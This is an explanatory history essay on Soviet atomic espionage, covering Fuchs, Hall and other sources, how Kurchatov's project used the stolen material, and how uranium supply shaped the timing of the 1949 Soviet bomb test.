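# Soviet atomic espionage and the pace of the early nuclear arms race

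## What did it take to build an atomic bomb in the 1940s?

During and just after the Second World War, Soviet intelligence collected secrets from the British and American work on the atomic bomb. Its most important sources included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with a British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which followed the design of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. The test ended the monopoly on atomic weapons that the United States had held since July 1945, and it came sooner than most people in Washington expected.

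How much the spies affected that date depends on what a bomb project requires. It takes knowledge, which a person can carry out of a laboratory on paper, but much of the project is ore, factories and labour.

### Fissile material

Every atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element the atom is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that the split released a great deal of energy, and Frisch named it fission.

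Fission became a military matter because it can start a chain reaction. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project* that a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei and free more neutrons in turn. If, on average, fewer than one neutron from each fission causes another, the reaction dies out. If the average is exactly one, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. If the average is two, a single fission leads to about a thousand after ten rounds and about a million after twenty. A bomb goes through many such rounds in around a millionth of a second.

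Neutrons that reach the surface of a lump of uranium escape without splitting another atom. A small lump has more surface relative to its volume, so it loses a larger share of its neutrons this way. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) defines the critical mass as the amount at which each fission causes, on average, one more.

Ordinary uranium will not explode in any amount, because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235, the isotope that can, makes up only 0.7 percent. A bomb therefore needs fissile material, which in the 1940s meant either uranium highly enriched in uranium-235 or a new element, plutonium. Each had to be produced by a different method.

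Enrichment means separating uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically the same, so engineers have to exploit a weight difference of only about one percent. One way is to push uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter atoms cross slightly more readily, and to repeat this very many times. Gosling reports that in 1940 a single laboratory instrument that sorted atoms with a magnet would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

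The other route uses the common isotope, uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons in a reactor and turns, in steps, into plutonium-239. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium at Berkeley in February 1941, and by May he had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Since plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used uranium, which looked cheaper and simpler than separating isotopes. But this route required a reactor. The first, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stand in 1942, took 400 tons of graphite and more than fifty tons of uranium metal and oxide, and it was only an experiment. Making plutonium in quantity required far larger reactors and a chemical plant to extract it.

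### Two bomb designs

The fissile material in a bomb has to stay below the critical mass until detonation and then exceed it very quickly. The gun design does this by firing one piece of enriched uranium into another. Los Alamos was so confident in this design that, according to *The Manhattan Project*, it saw no need to test the weapon before using it in war. The first uranium gun bomb to explode was the one dropped on Hiroshima.

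The laboratory at first planned to use a gun for plutonium as well. Early samples of plutonium, made with a particle accelerator at Berkeley, were quite pure. Plutonium from a reactor is less pure because some of its atoms absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240. Nuclei of that isotope often split spontaneously, releasing neutrons. These would start the chain reaction while the two pieces of plutonium were still moving together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. Seaborg had warned of this, and measurements on the first reactor-made plutonium confirmed his warning. According to the Department of Energy, the project gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944.

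That left the implosion design, in which explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it inward from all sides. The squeezed metal is denser, so its neutrons are more likely to hit a nucleus before they escape, and the core passes the critical point much faster than a gun could bring two pieces together. Implosion was also far harder to get right. It had been a low priority until then, and in the summer of 1944 it still seemed unlikely to work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the whole laboratory around it, and the designers wanted a full test before anyone relied on the design.

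A country that wanted a bomb faced a trade-off between two materials. Enriched uranium was very hard to make but fairly easy to use, while plutonium promised to be easier to make but was useless without implosion. A project that chose plutonium could not learn from its own measurements that a gun design would fail until it had made some plutonium to measure, which is one reason information from inside Los Alamos was valuable.

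### The American project

President Roosevelt approved government support for American uranium research in October 1939, after a letter from Albert Einstein, but the first funding, in February 1940, was only $6,000. A British report in July 1941 sped up the American work. In it, the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, concluded that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons others had imagined, and could be ready in about two years. On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt told his science chief, Vannevar Bush, to push the research as fast as possible.

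The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, from which the Manhattan Project took its name, on 13 August 1942. A month later it put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of the project. Fermi's reactor first ran on 2 December.

Groves spent heavily to save time. Nobody knew in late 1942 which way of making fissile material would work, so the project went ahead with plants for gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium at the same time, and skipped the small trial plants that manufacturers would normally build first. DuPont, the chemical firm that Groves wanted for the plutonium works, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. Gosling reports that Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*, the project employed nearly 130,000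 people at its peak, and more than 80 percent of the money went on building and running the plants that made fissile material.

Los Alamos, where Fuchs and Hall worked, accounted for only a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost. A spy there could pass on the physicists' conclusions and help another country avoid mistaken approaches, but that country would still have to build and pay for its own production plants.

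The project tested its plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a second plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

### Soviet physics before the war

Soviet scientists knew of the idea before spies reported on it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes a strong community of physicists that had grown up in the 1920s and 1930s, above all in Leningrad. Abram Ioffe ran the institute there that trained most of the later bomb project's leaders. Two men in that circle, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, already worked on chemical chain reactions. In 1939 they turned to uranium and studied the conditions needed for a nuclear chain reaction, whether controlled or explosive. They published this work openly,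 and *Ya B Zeldovich and nuclear power* (Ponomarev, 2014) lists three of their papers in Soviet physics journals from 1939 and 1940.

A further paper, which the German invasion kept out of print, went on to the critical mass for a bomb. Their answer was a matter of kilograms. Frisch and his colleague Rudolf Peierls had reached the same sort of figure in Birmingham in 1940, in the secret memorandum that led to the MAUD Committee, and both pairs had started from the same published article by Peierls. (Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it.)

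In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, two younger colleagues of the Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov, discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Kurchatov insisted on a check, so they repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station, where the ground above blocked cosmic rays. In 1944 the same process ruled out the plutonium gun at Los Alamos. Soviet physicists already understood spontaneous fission, so they would not need a report of that problem explained to them.

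The overall quality of prewar Soviet nuclear research is disputed. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, put it on a par with the work of the best laboratories in the world, and they quote Petrzhak's opinion that without the war his country might have had a chain reaction before 1942. However, they write for the institute that grew out of the wartime bomb laboratory, on a patriotic anniversary, and they carelessly date the Manhattan Project to the summer of 1940, two years too early.

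Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, was less impressed. He thought Soviet physics in general had done well, but nuclear physics "was not very strong". Discoveries came too fast in the West, and news of them arrived late. The cyclotron, the particle accelerator that much of this research depended on, took from the early 1930s until the end of 1940 to reach normal operation. From 1937 Stalin's police also arrested many of the most promising scientists in every field and shot some of them.

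Peierls is probably nearer the truth, but the two views differ less here than they seem to. Readers can profit from a stolen report only if they can judge whether it is sound, repeat the calculations, and see which experiments it makes unnecessary. That takes a modest number of very good people, and the Soviet Union had them. When Soviet intelligence showed Kurchatov the MAUD report in the autumn of 1942, he recognised the work of first-rate physicists. He also concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought, which they had not realised despite their own head start.

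### The Soviet project

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and uranium research in the Soviet Union almost stopped. Kurchatov spent the following months demagnetising warships to protect them from mines. A copy of the MAUD report reached Moscow that October through a British spy, but the Soviet government did not act on it for a year. The German army was approaching the capital, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the report was a trick.

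On 28 September 1942 Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, signed the State Defense Committee's Decree No. 2352 (1942). It instructed the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium, set up a special laboratory, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The order came during the battle of Stalingrad, and the work fell behind schedule. The Council of People's Commissars' progress report from the following February, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), shows that a piece of separation equipment due on 1 January existed only as a draft.

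Kurchatov took charge that same month, though he doubted that this was the right use of people's time in the middle of a war. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, his Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. In 1944 it had a staff of 100, including support workers. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". On 3 December the State Defense Committee handed supervision of uranium work to Beria, who had more power to get things done than Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister previously responsible. The work sped up but was still laboratory research; Holloway notes that in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people.

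The bombing of Hiroshima turned the Soviet project into a crash programme. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed an edict of the State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria, two of them physicists, with authority over everything from uranium prospecting to the bomb itself. The thirteenth point of the same edict made Beria responsible for organising foreign intelligence work to obtain fuller technical and economic information on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the country had just lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, most of them miners, prospectors and builders.

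Khariton became head of the new weapons laboratory in the spring of 1946, which made him, in Holloway's phrase, "essentially the Soviet Oppenheimer". That June, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) gave the laboratory two bombs to build. RDS-1 was to be the counterpart of the American plutonium bomb, and RDS-2 the counterpart of the uranium gun bomb. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started up on 25 December 1946, four years after Fermi's, and the first production reactor followed in June 1948. After delays caused by uranium supply and reactor trouble, RDS-1 exploded on the Kazakh steppe on 29 August 1949. The Americans detected the explosion from the air and called it Joe-1.

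The Soviet Union took four years to get from the edict to its first test. Peierls judged this about as long as the Americans had needed, which holds if the American count starts with Roosevelt's go-ahead in October 1941. The Americans took just under three years from the founding of the Manhattan Engineer District to the New Mexico test. By either count, the Soviet Union kept close to the American pace with a much smaller industrial base and a ruined country, though it had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

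This raises two questions. The first is whether, without Fuchs, Hall and the other spies, the Soviet test would have come years later, months later, or at about the same time. The second is how much the spying drove American escalation, first to the hydrogen bomb and then to the arms build-up of the 1950s. Answering the first does not settle the second. Even if the spying saved Stalin several years, it might have changed little in Washington, because the Americans might have built bigger weapons anyway. Catching the spies could also have alarmed the Americans even if the spying had saved him no time.

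## What did the spies pass on, and how did the Soviet project use it?

A common estimate is that Soviet agents took about 10,000 pages of material from the British and American bomb projects. The figure is believable, since Kurchatov told Beria in a September 1944 letter, reproduced by Kovalchuk and colleagues, that he had spent the past month studying 3,000 new pages. But the page count is a poor guide to the material's value, because a good physicist could describe a working bomb in a short memorandum, and thousands of pages on isotope separation were of limited help to a country that had not yet built a separation plant.

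### How historians know

The earliest evidence came from the 1950 confessions of Fuchs, the Los Alamos machinist David Greenglass, and Harry Gold, the American chemist who carried messages for both. People who confess to spying have reasons to slant their accounts. John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) that Fuchs played down what he had done in Britain after the war, perhaps hoping for a lighter sentence.

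American codebreakers had better evidence, which the public did not see until 1995. The US Army had collected coded cables between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers in the United States, and its analysts read all or part of about 3,000 of them in a programme known as Venona. The codebreakers' agency, AFSA (1950), listed the results in a memo of August 1950. Cables from the second half of 1944 had led to Fuchs, whose cover name was Rest. A cable of 12 November 1944 contained Theodore Hall's real name, uncoded. The memo also wrongly describes Greenglass as an atomic scientist and as the husband of Julius Rosenberg's sister. In fact, Rosenberg had married Greenglass's sister.

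Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, filled many of the gaps. In the 1990s he got access to KGB files and copied passages into notebooks that he later made public. Outsiders cannot check his transcriptions against the originals, but the notebooks fit the Venona cables well where the two overlap.

All this concerns the civilian service, which changed its name several times in these years and which historians call by its final name, the KGB. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, ran its own atomic spies, and Haynes says almost nothing has leaked from its archive. Some of the cover names in Venona also remain unidentified, so the list of known spies is probably incomplete.

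### The sources

John Cairncross supplied the first important document. He was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British minister who chaired a committee overseeing the atomic work, and he saw the reports that came to Hankey's office. In the autumn of 1941 he passed the MAUD report to Anatoly Gorsky, the KGB's man at the London embassy, and it went on to Moscow. The report estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and recommended a method of separating it. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Russian translation Kurchatov read is now in print, so the report certainly arrived. Holloway and Haynes both name Cairncross as the source.

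The KGB had much less success in the United States. In late 1941 a communist doctor told its New York office that a Columbia University physicist had been gossiping about an American delegation going to London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. The office could not make sense of this, but Cairncross confirmed the visit. Moscow then sent New York a list of leading American scientists to recruit. According to Haynes, the KGB recruited none of them. It pursued Oppenheimer until 1945, and he rebuffed every approach.

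Klaus Fuchs was by far the most valuable source. He joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. In May 1941 Peierls recruited him to the British bomb project in Birmingham, and Fuchs soon offered his help to the GRU through a fellow German exile. Fuchs's confession dates the first contact to 1942, Haynes dates it to 1943, and Fuchs's biographers generally put it in 1941. In late 1943 he moved to New York with Peierls to work on gaseous diffusion, the porous-barrier method of enriching uranium. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, lists him as one of three Britons with complete access to that work.

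When Fuchs crossed the Atlantic, the GRU transferred him to the KGB and passed on its instructions for his first meeting. Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and his contact was to wear gloves and hold a third glove. The KGB thought this ridiculous, but it worked, and the contact, Gold, became his courier. In August 1944 Fuchs moved to the Theoretical Physics Division at Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion. Hans Bethe, who ran the division, later told FBI agents that Fuchs knew as much secret information as anyone there and hardly needed to ask questions.

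Fuchs gave the Soviet Union written, quantitative data on gaseous diffusion. From Los Alamos he sent information on the behaviour of plutonium and a description of the implosion bomb. The Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, mentions a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs reported in September 1945 how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and what improved bombs they were considering. He returned to Britain in 1946 to head theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and kept spying there, passing on some early American work on the hydrogen bomb, among other things. Through him, the Soviet leadership also knew that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. The evidence against Fuchs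 is very strong, since his confession, Gold's confession, the decrypted cables and Vassiliev's notes all agree on the main points.

Theodore Hall, who ranks next, had graduated from Harvard at eighteen and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. On home leave in New York in October 1944, he found a Soviet intelligence officer, with some difficulty, and volunteered. The timing was lucky for the KGB, because Gold had missed some meetings, Fuchs had left for New Mexico, and the two were out of contact for some months. Hall's first report listed the leading people at Los Alamos and their work. Later he described the implosion bomb. Savile Sax, his college roommate, made the first courier trip.

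The case against Hall rests on Venona, Vassiliev, and some late remarks of his own that stopped just short of a confession. AFSA noted in 1950 that the FBI could not arrest him because no evidence outside the secret cables implicated him. Gold could not testify against him because Hall had used other couriers. Hall remained free until his death in 1999.

David Greenglass was an Army sergeant who machined moulds for the explosive lenses, the charges shaped to compress the core evenly. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a large network of industrial spies and recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass gave Gold sketches of the lens moulds, and testified that he had also supplied a diagram of the whole bomb with an explanation. He later retracted parts of his testimony about his sister Ethel, but the cables confirm that he spied. His drawings made a great impression at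 the Rosenbergs' trial in 1951, but impressed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy less. A Soviet officer had once asked him for a formula concerning the lenses, which he lacked the training to provide. When Gold proposed visiting Greenglass again, Gold's Soviet superior said it was not worth the trouble.

Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on the Anglo-Canadian reactor project in Montreal. He visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of building the reactors that made American plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. GRU officers already knew he was a communist when they approached him. He confessed to giving them a written report on what he knew about atomic energy and small samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in 1945, exposed him, and the case became a public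 scandal in early 1946.

May claimed that most of what he passed on was about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy replied that he had access to far more than was public even in 1951, and that it was prudent to assume he had told everything. That assumption is sensible for a security officer, but it is not evidence of what May told. The committee reasoned the same way about Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor physicist who disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950. It ranked him as the second most damaging source while admitting that he might have betrayed nothing before he left.

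Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and another Rosenberg recruit, worked for Kellex, the firm that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The KGB wanted him to move there, but he refused because he had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York and did not want to live in Oak Ridge. He stayed in the firm's New York design office. Researchers identified him only in 2009, with the help of Vassiliev's notebooks.

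George Koval was born in America to communist parents who took the family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He trained as an engineer in Moscow, and the GRU sent him back to the United States as an industrial spy. The US Army then drafted him, trained him and, by chance, posted him to the Manhattan Project, where he worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio. He saw parts of the production side that nobody at Los Alamos saw, but it is unclear what he sent to Moscow. Russia did not acknowledge him until 2007, and Haynes questions how much of the little information about him is reliable.

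Oscar Seborer was an engineer at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and moved to the Soviet bloc in 1951. Haynes and his fellow historian Harvey Klehr identified him as a spy in 2019 from FBI files. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, the best evidence of what he gave is that a member of his ring told an informant Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". This remark is second-hand and vague, and shows little more than that people around Seborer believed he had passed on something important.

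Most specialists now think the KGB invented Perseus, supposedly another physicist who spied at Los Alamos. They think it combined parts of Hall's story with misdirection, either to protect Hall, who was still alive, or to advertise its own importance. Vladimir Chikov, a KGB colonel who handled public relations, made the story public in a Russian weekly in 1991, and for some years it seemed true. The cover name Pers does appear in the Venona cables, but it belonged to McNutt.

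### Why security missed them

Security staff at Los Alamos opened mail and listened to telephone calls, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they did not catch one spy there. They and the FBI did better at other sites. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia and then Chicago, was working for the GRU when FBI agents saw him with one of its officers. The Army activated his reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, brought notes about his work to a local communist organiser whose house the FBI had bugged, and he was soon out of the project.

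In both cases the FBI was watching the other party to the meeting, not Gold or Sax. The remaining safeguard was the background check, and Fuchs received hardly any. The British government had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports called him a communist, but it could not verify them and vouched for him anyway. The Manhattan District accepted Britain's assurance without inquiry because Britain was a sovereign ally. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and Haynes ranks it fourth among the security services' concerns, after Germany, Japan and Italy.

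The project also limited workers to the information their jobs required, and this rule worked for most of them. About 200,000 people took part in the three countries, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that only a few hundred could have made sweeping disclosures. The rule offered little protection against Fuchs, however, because a theorist calculating how a bomb would implode had to see most of the design.

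### The most useful information

In 1941 and 1942 the most valuable thing a spy could tell Moscow was that a bomb was feasible and that Britain meant to build one. Soviet theorists had already put the critical mass at 10 kilograms, but a calculation alone was weak grounds for taking men and metal from the front. The MAUD report was stronger evidence because it gave a government committee's judgement and a timetable. Moscow wasted much of this advantage by taking a year to act, and it ended with Hiroshima, after which everyone knew that a bomb worked.

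The warning that reactor-made plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb stayed useful for longer. Holloway says this was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no reactor-made plutonium to measure. The cyclotron in Kurchatov's laboratory, which started up in September 1944, could make only traces of plutonium, which were too pure to reveal the problem, and he had no reactor until December 1946. Without the warning, his designers could have spent those two years on a plutonium gun.

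The Soviets learned what to build instead from the description of the implosion bomb. Implosion fails if the squeeze is even slightly uneven, and the Americans had tried many arrangements of explosives before they found one that worked. Fuchs told the Soviet designers how that one was put together. Hall, who did not know that Fuchs was a spy, gave a separate account, and Greenglass's sketches from the workshop gave some support. Soviet intelligence was afraid of being fooled, so the agreement between the sources mattered about as much as the content. The Americans could have planted one false document, but they would have had trouble planting matching ones through a senior theorist, a teenage physicist and a machinist.

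Victor Weisskopf, another Los Alamos theorist, told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped Soviet scientists most by telling them which lines of work to ignore. Haynes agrees, arguing that the Soviet Union had plenty of theory and gained from espionage the practical knowledge of what worked, what failed and what cost too much.

### What the Americans published

Part of that practical knowledge was soon on sale in bookshops. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and chain reactions. It stated that graphite reactors at Hanford had made plutonium in quantity and that chemists had extracted it, and it outlined the methods the project had used to separate uranium-235. Groves had approved the report partly so that everyone who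 had worked on the project would know what they could and could not discuss. A Russian translation followed within months, in an edition of about 30,000 copies.

The Smyth Report did not mention implosion. It discussed bomb assembly only in general terms, with the gun as the obvious method, and did not reveal that a gun would fail with reactor plutonium. A Soviet designer relying only on the report would have been led straight towards the mistake Los Alamos made in planning a plutonium gun. The report also omitted the engineering details of the plants, such as how to make the barriers for gaseous diffusion.

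So the value of the stolen material depended on the subject. No published source could replace what Fuchs and Hall supplied on weapon design. On fissile material, the public Smyth Report revealed much of the strategic lesson that Haynes credits to the spies, namely which routes had succeeded. The spies added detail and a head start of up to two years. Unlike the secret reports, the Smyth Report could also be shared openly with Kurchatov's engineers.

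### How Kurchatov used it

Beria suspected the Cambridge-educated spies in London, including Cairncross, because their information seemed too good. A KGB officer quoted by the Carnegie Quarterly recalled that Beria thought from the beginning that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending hugely on work with no future. That worry was reasonable in 1941, when no one had yet achieved a chain reaction.

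Kurchatov therefore became the main reader of the intelligence, and for a long time almost the only one. He began with the MAUD material in the autumn of 1942, and on 27 November he sent Molotov an analysis that urged a much larger effort under a special government committee. In March 1943 he wrote two long letters to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier, by hand and without copies. The letters show how carefully he worked. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, a younger weapons scientist, quote them in an essay reposted by the online library Libmonster.

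Much of the material only confirmed what Kurchatov already knew. Frisch had verified the Soviet discovery of spontaneous fission, and the British idea of driving two pieces of uranium together at high speed was "not at all new to Soviet physicists", since Flerov had proposed the same thing. Kurchatov found some conclusions dubious or poorly supported. He was surprised that the British preferred gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning the gas. His surprise was reasonable, since centrifuges later proved far more economical. Yet his laboratory's work plan that spring, as Kovalchuk and colleagues describe it, was to choose between diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Western success, or the report of it, seems to have influenced him more than his own first judgement.

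Kurchatov's letter of 22 March shows how he combined espionage with published research. He had noticed a few fragmentary remarks in the intelligence material suggesting that a reactor might produce a substitute for uranium-235. He went back to articles that American physicists had published in 1940, before the censorship began, and reasoned from them that element 94, which he called eka-osmium and the Americans had named plutonium, should fission with great energy. Chemists could extract it from a reactor, so a bomb made of it would not need isotope separation. The Soviet project eventually took this route to its first bomb.

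In the same month Kurchatov told Pervukhin that the material let his laboratory "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. He had to share what he learned without revealing its source, so he would propose a promising line of research or suggest an idea in a seminar, and leave his colleagues to work it out for themselves. According to Holloway, Khariton saw some of the documents, but many of the scientists assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same questions. Kurchatov gained a great reputation for intuition. When the truth emerged around 1990, some of the people who had worked under him found it painful.

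Under this arrangement, Soviet scientists repeated most of the work they received, partly because they could not cite documents they were not allowed to mention, and partly by choice. Agents' reports contained errors. One that reached Beria in the summer of 1945 correctly predicted a test of a plutonium bomb, but gave the date as 10 July, six days too early, and expected a yield of 5 kilotons, about a quarter of the real one. A mistake of that size in the design data could have ruined a bomb. The designers also had to understand each part well enough to make it from Soviet materials with Soviet tools. Wellerstein concludes that the stolen information was an additional resource that the Soviet project never entirely trusted, and that the rechecking makes its value very hard to measure.

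The Soviet project copied American work despite Beria's distrust of the intelligence. In October 1945 he received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to follow the American design because they were under pressure to work fast. The Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy, because exact copies are more expensive. Beria also distrusted his own scientists. On a visit to the plutonium plant, he asked how he could know that the metal in front of him was plutonium. After the test in August 1949, he drove up to a physicist who had watched the American explosions at Bikini Atoll three years earlier and asked whether this one had looked the same.

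Russian veterans have argued ever since about how much credit the spies deserve. *Ex KGB*, a 1990s report in The Moscow Times, quotes Vyacheslav Trubnikov, then deputy head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, who admitted that the project had used stolen information but said a bomb was "not such a simple device that someone could look at and copy". Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists had made the first Soviet bomb. Both men had reputations at stake, but Khariton had himself chosen to copy the American design and said so. The spies gave him a design he could trust once his own people had checked it, but the project still had to produce the plutonium. Wellerstein notes that the spies supplied some information on production, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the process themselves.

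## What decided the date of the first Soviet test?

Soviet planners first set the test for 1947. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the weapons laboratory that Khariton once ran, reports that they had already postponed it by January 1947, when Stalin received the project's leaders in the Kremlin. He says no one was harshly punished for the delay. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, traces the later deadlines through the published decrees. The order of June 1946 required experimental models of both bombs by 1 September 1947. In February 1948 the Council of Ministers conceded that the designers had missed their deadlines, attributed the delay to the novelty of the work and unforeseen difficulties, and gave them until 1 March 1949 to present the plutonium bomb. The test took place almost six months after that date.

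The first Soviet test came earlier than American forecasters expected. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects their forecasts. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. Physicists who had known their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to say five or six. In September 1948, when the first Soviet production reactor had been running for three months, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the probable date at mid-1953.

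The Soviet planners and Groves both misjudged how long it would take to obtain uranium and turn it into plutonium. The planners were too optimistic, while Groves thought this work would delay Stalin by a decade or more.

### The uranium shortage

In August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where the project's uranium would come from. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the search for uranium began in a kind of panic. The State Defense Committee had ordered the creation of a uranium industry in November 1942, but geologists did little prospecting during the war. Shamberg reports that in April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including builders, and that donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore along paths in the Pamir mountains. The country produced about 2 tons of uranium in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945, but Kurchatov needed about 50 tons for an experimental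 reactor alone.

The United States and Britain tried to make the Soviet uranium shortage permanent. Groves used the Combined Development Trust to gain control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. He also had bombers attack the plant north of Berlin where the Auer Company had made uranium metal for the German project, because the plant lay in the future Soviet zone. American troops found 1,000 tons of uranium oxide in an area due to pass to the Soviet Union and removed it before they withdrew.

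This policy's weakness was that it covered only known uranium. Before the war, uranium was used mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it and most experts thought it was rare, but it turned out to be fairly common. Gordin still thinks the monopoly hampered the Soviet project significantly, and he is probably right about the first two years, when Kurchatov could not yet rely on new mines. The 1,000 tons of oxide would have met his early needs several times over.

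Kurchatov got his first large supply of uranium from Germany. In May 1945 Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, a physicist who later led Soviet work on gaseous diffusion, went there with a group of scientists in secret-police uniforms. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, retells their search. At a gas-mask factory in Berlin, a bookkeeper directed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of it, but not where to. A Rohes manager at first refused to tell them, but named Neustadt after Soviet counter-intelligence officers interrogated him overnight. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the physicists found nothing in the first nine. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery's warehouse.

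Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that this find saved a year on the first reactor. Chernyshev's version of the remark gives the saving as "several years". The lower figure fits the quantities better. Including what other teams found at the Auer plant, the Soviet Union took about 300 tons of uranium compounds and some metal from Germany. Chernyshev estimates that this haul could yield 150 to 200 tons of metal. The experimental reactor needed about 46 tons of uranium and the first production reactor 150, so the German stock could fill both, or nearly.

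By then, however, the new mines were producing. Eastern Europe supplied 60 tons of uranium in 1946 and 209 tons in 1947, and Soviet Central Asia added 66 tons in 1947. Without the German stock, Kurchatov would probably have had to wait well into 1947 for enough metal to start his experimental reactor. But even allowing for losses in processing, the mines had delivered enough for both reactors by the end of that year. The German uranium therefore saved far less than five years, the upper limit of Oleynikov's estimate for German resources of all kinds.

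The most important mines were in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet authorities already knew of the old Czechoslovak mine at Jáchymov but expected little from it. In 1946 prospectors found very large deposits on the German side, inside the Soviet zone. By 1949 Eastern Europe was supplying 979 tons of uranium a year, nearly five times the output of Central Asia. Miners in Central Asia dug more than 2,000 tons of ore for every ton of uranium. Chernyshev estimates that about 73 percent of the uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated by 1949 came from abroad.

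He also argues that an earlier decision by Stalin would hardly have produced the bomb sooner, because the country had no uranium to work with. This is only partly convincing, since after an earlier decision more geologists would also have been sent to look for uranium. But he has a point about the largest sources, which the Soviet Union could not reach until its army had occupied them.

### From ore to plutonium

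The main dates, which come mostly from Shamberg and Chernyshev, show how the tasks followed one another.

| Task | Date |
|---|---|
| First kilogram of uranium metal | late 1944 |
| Method for making pure graphite | August 1945 |
| Uranium metal in quantity | June to November 1946 |
| Experimental reactor starts | 25 December 1946 |
| Production reactor starts | June 1948 |
| Plutonium separation plant starts | 22 December 1948 |
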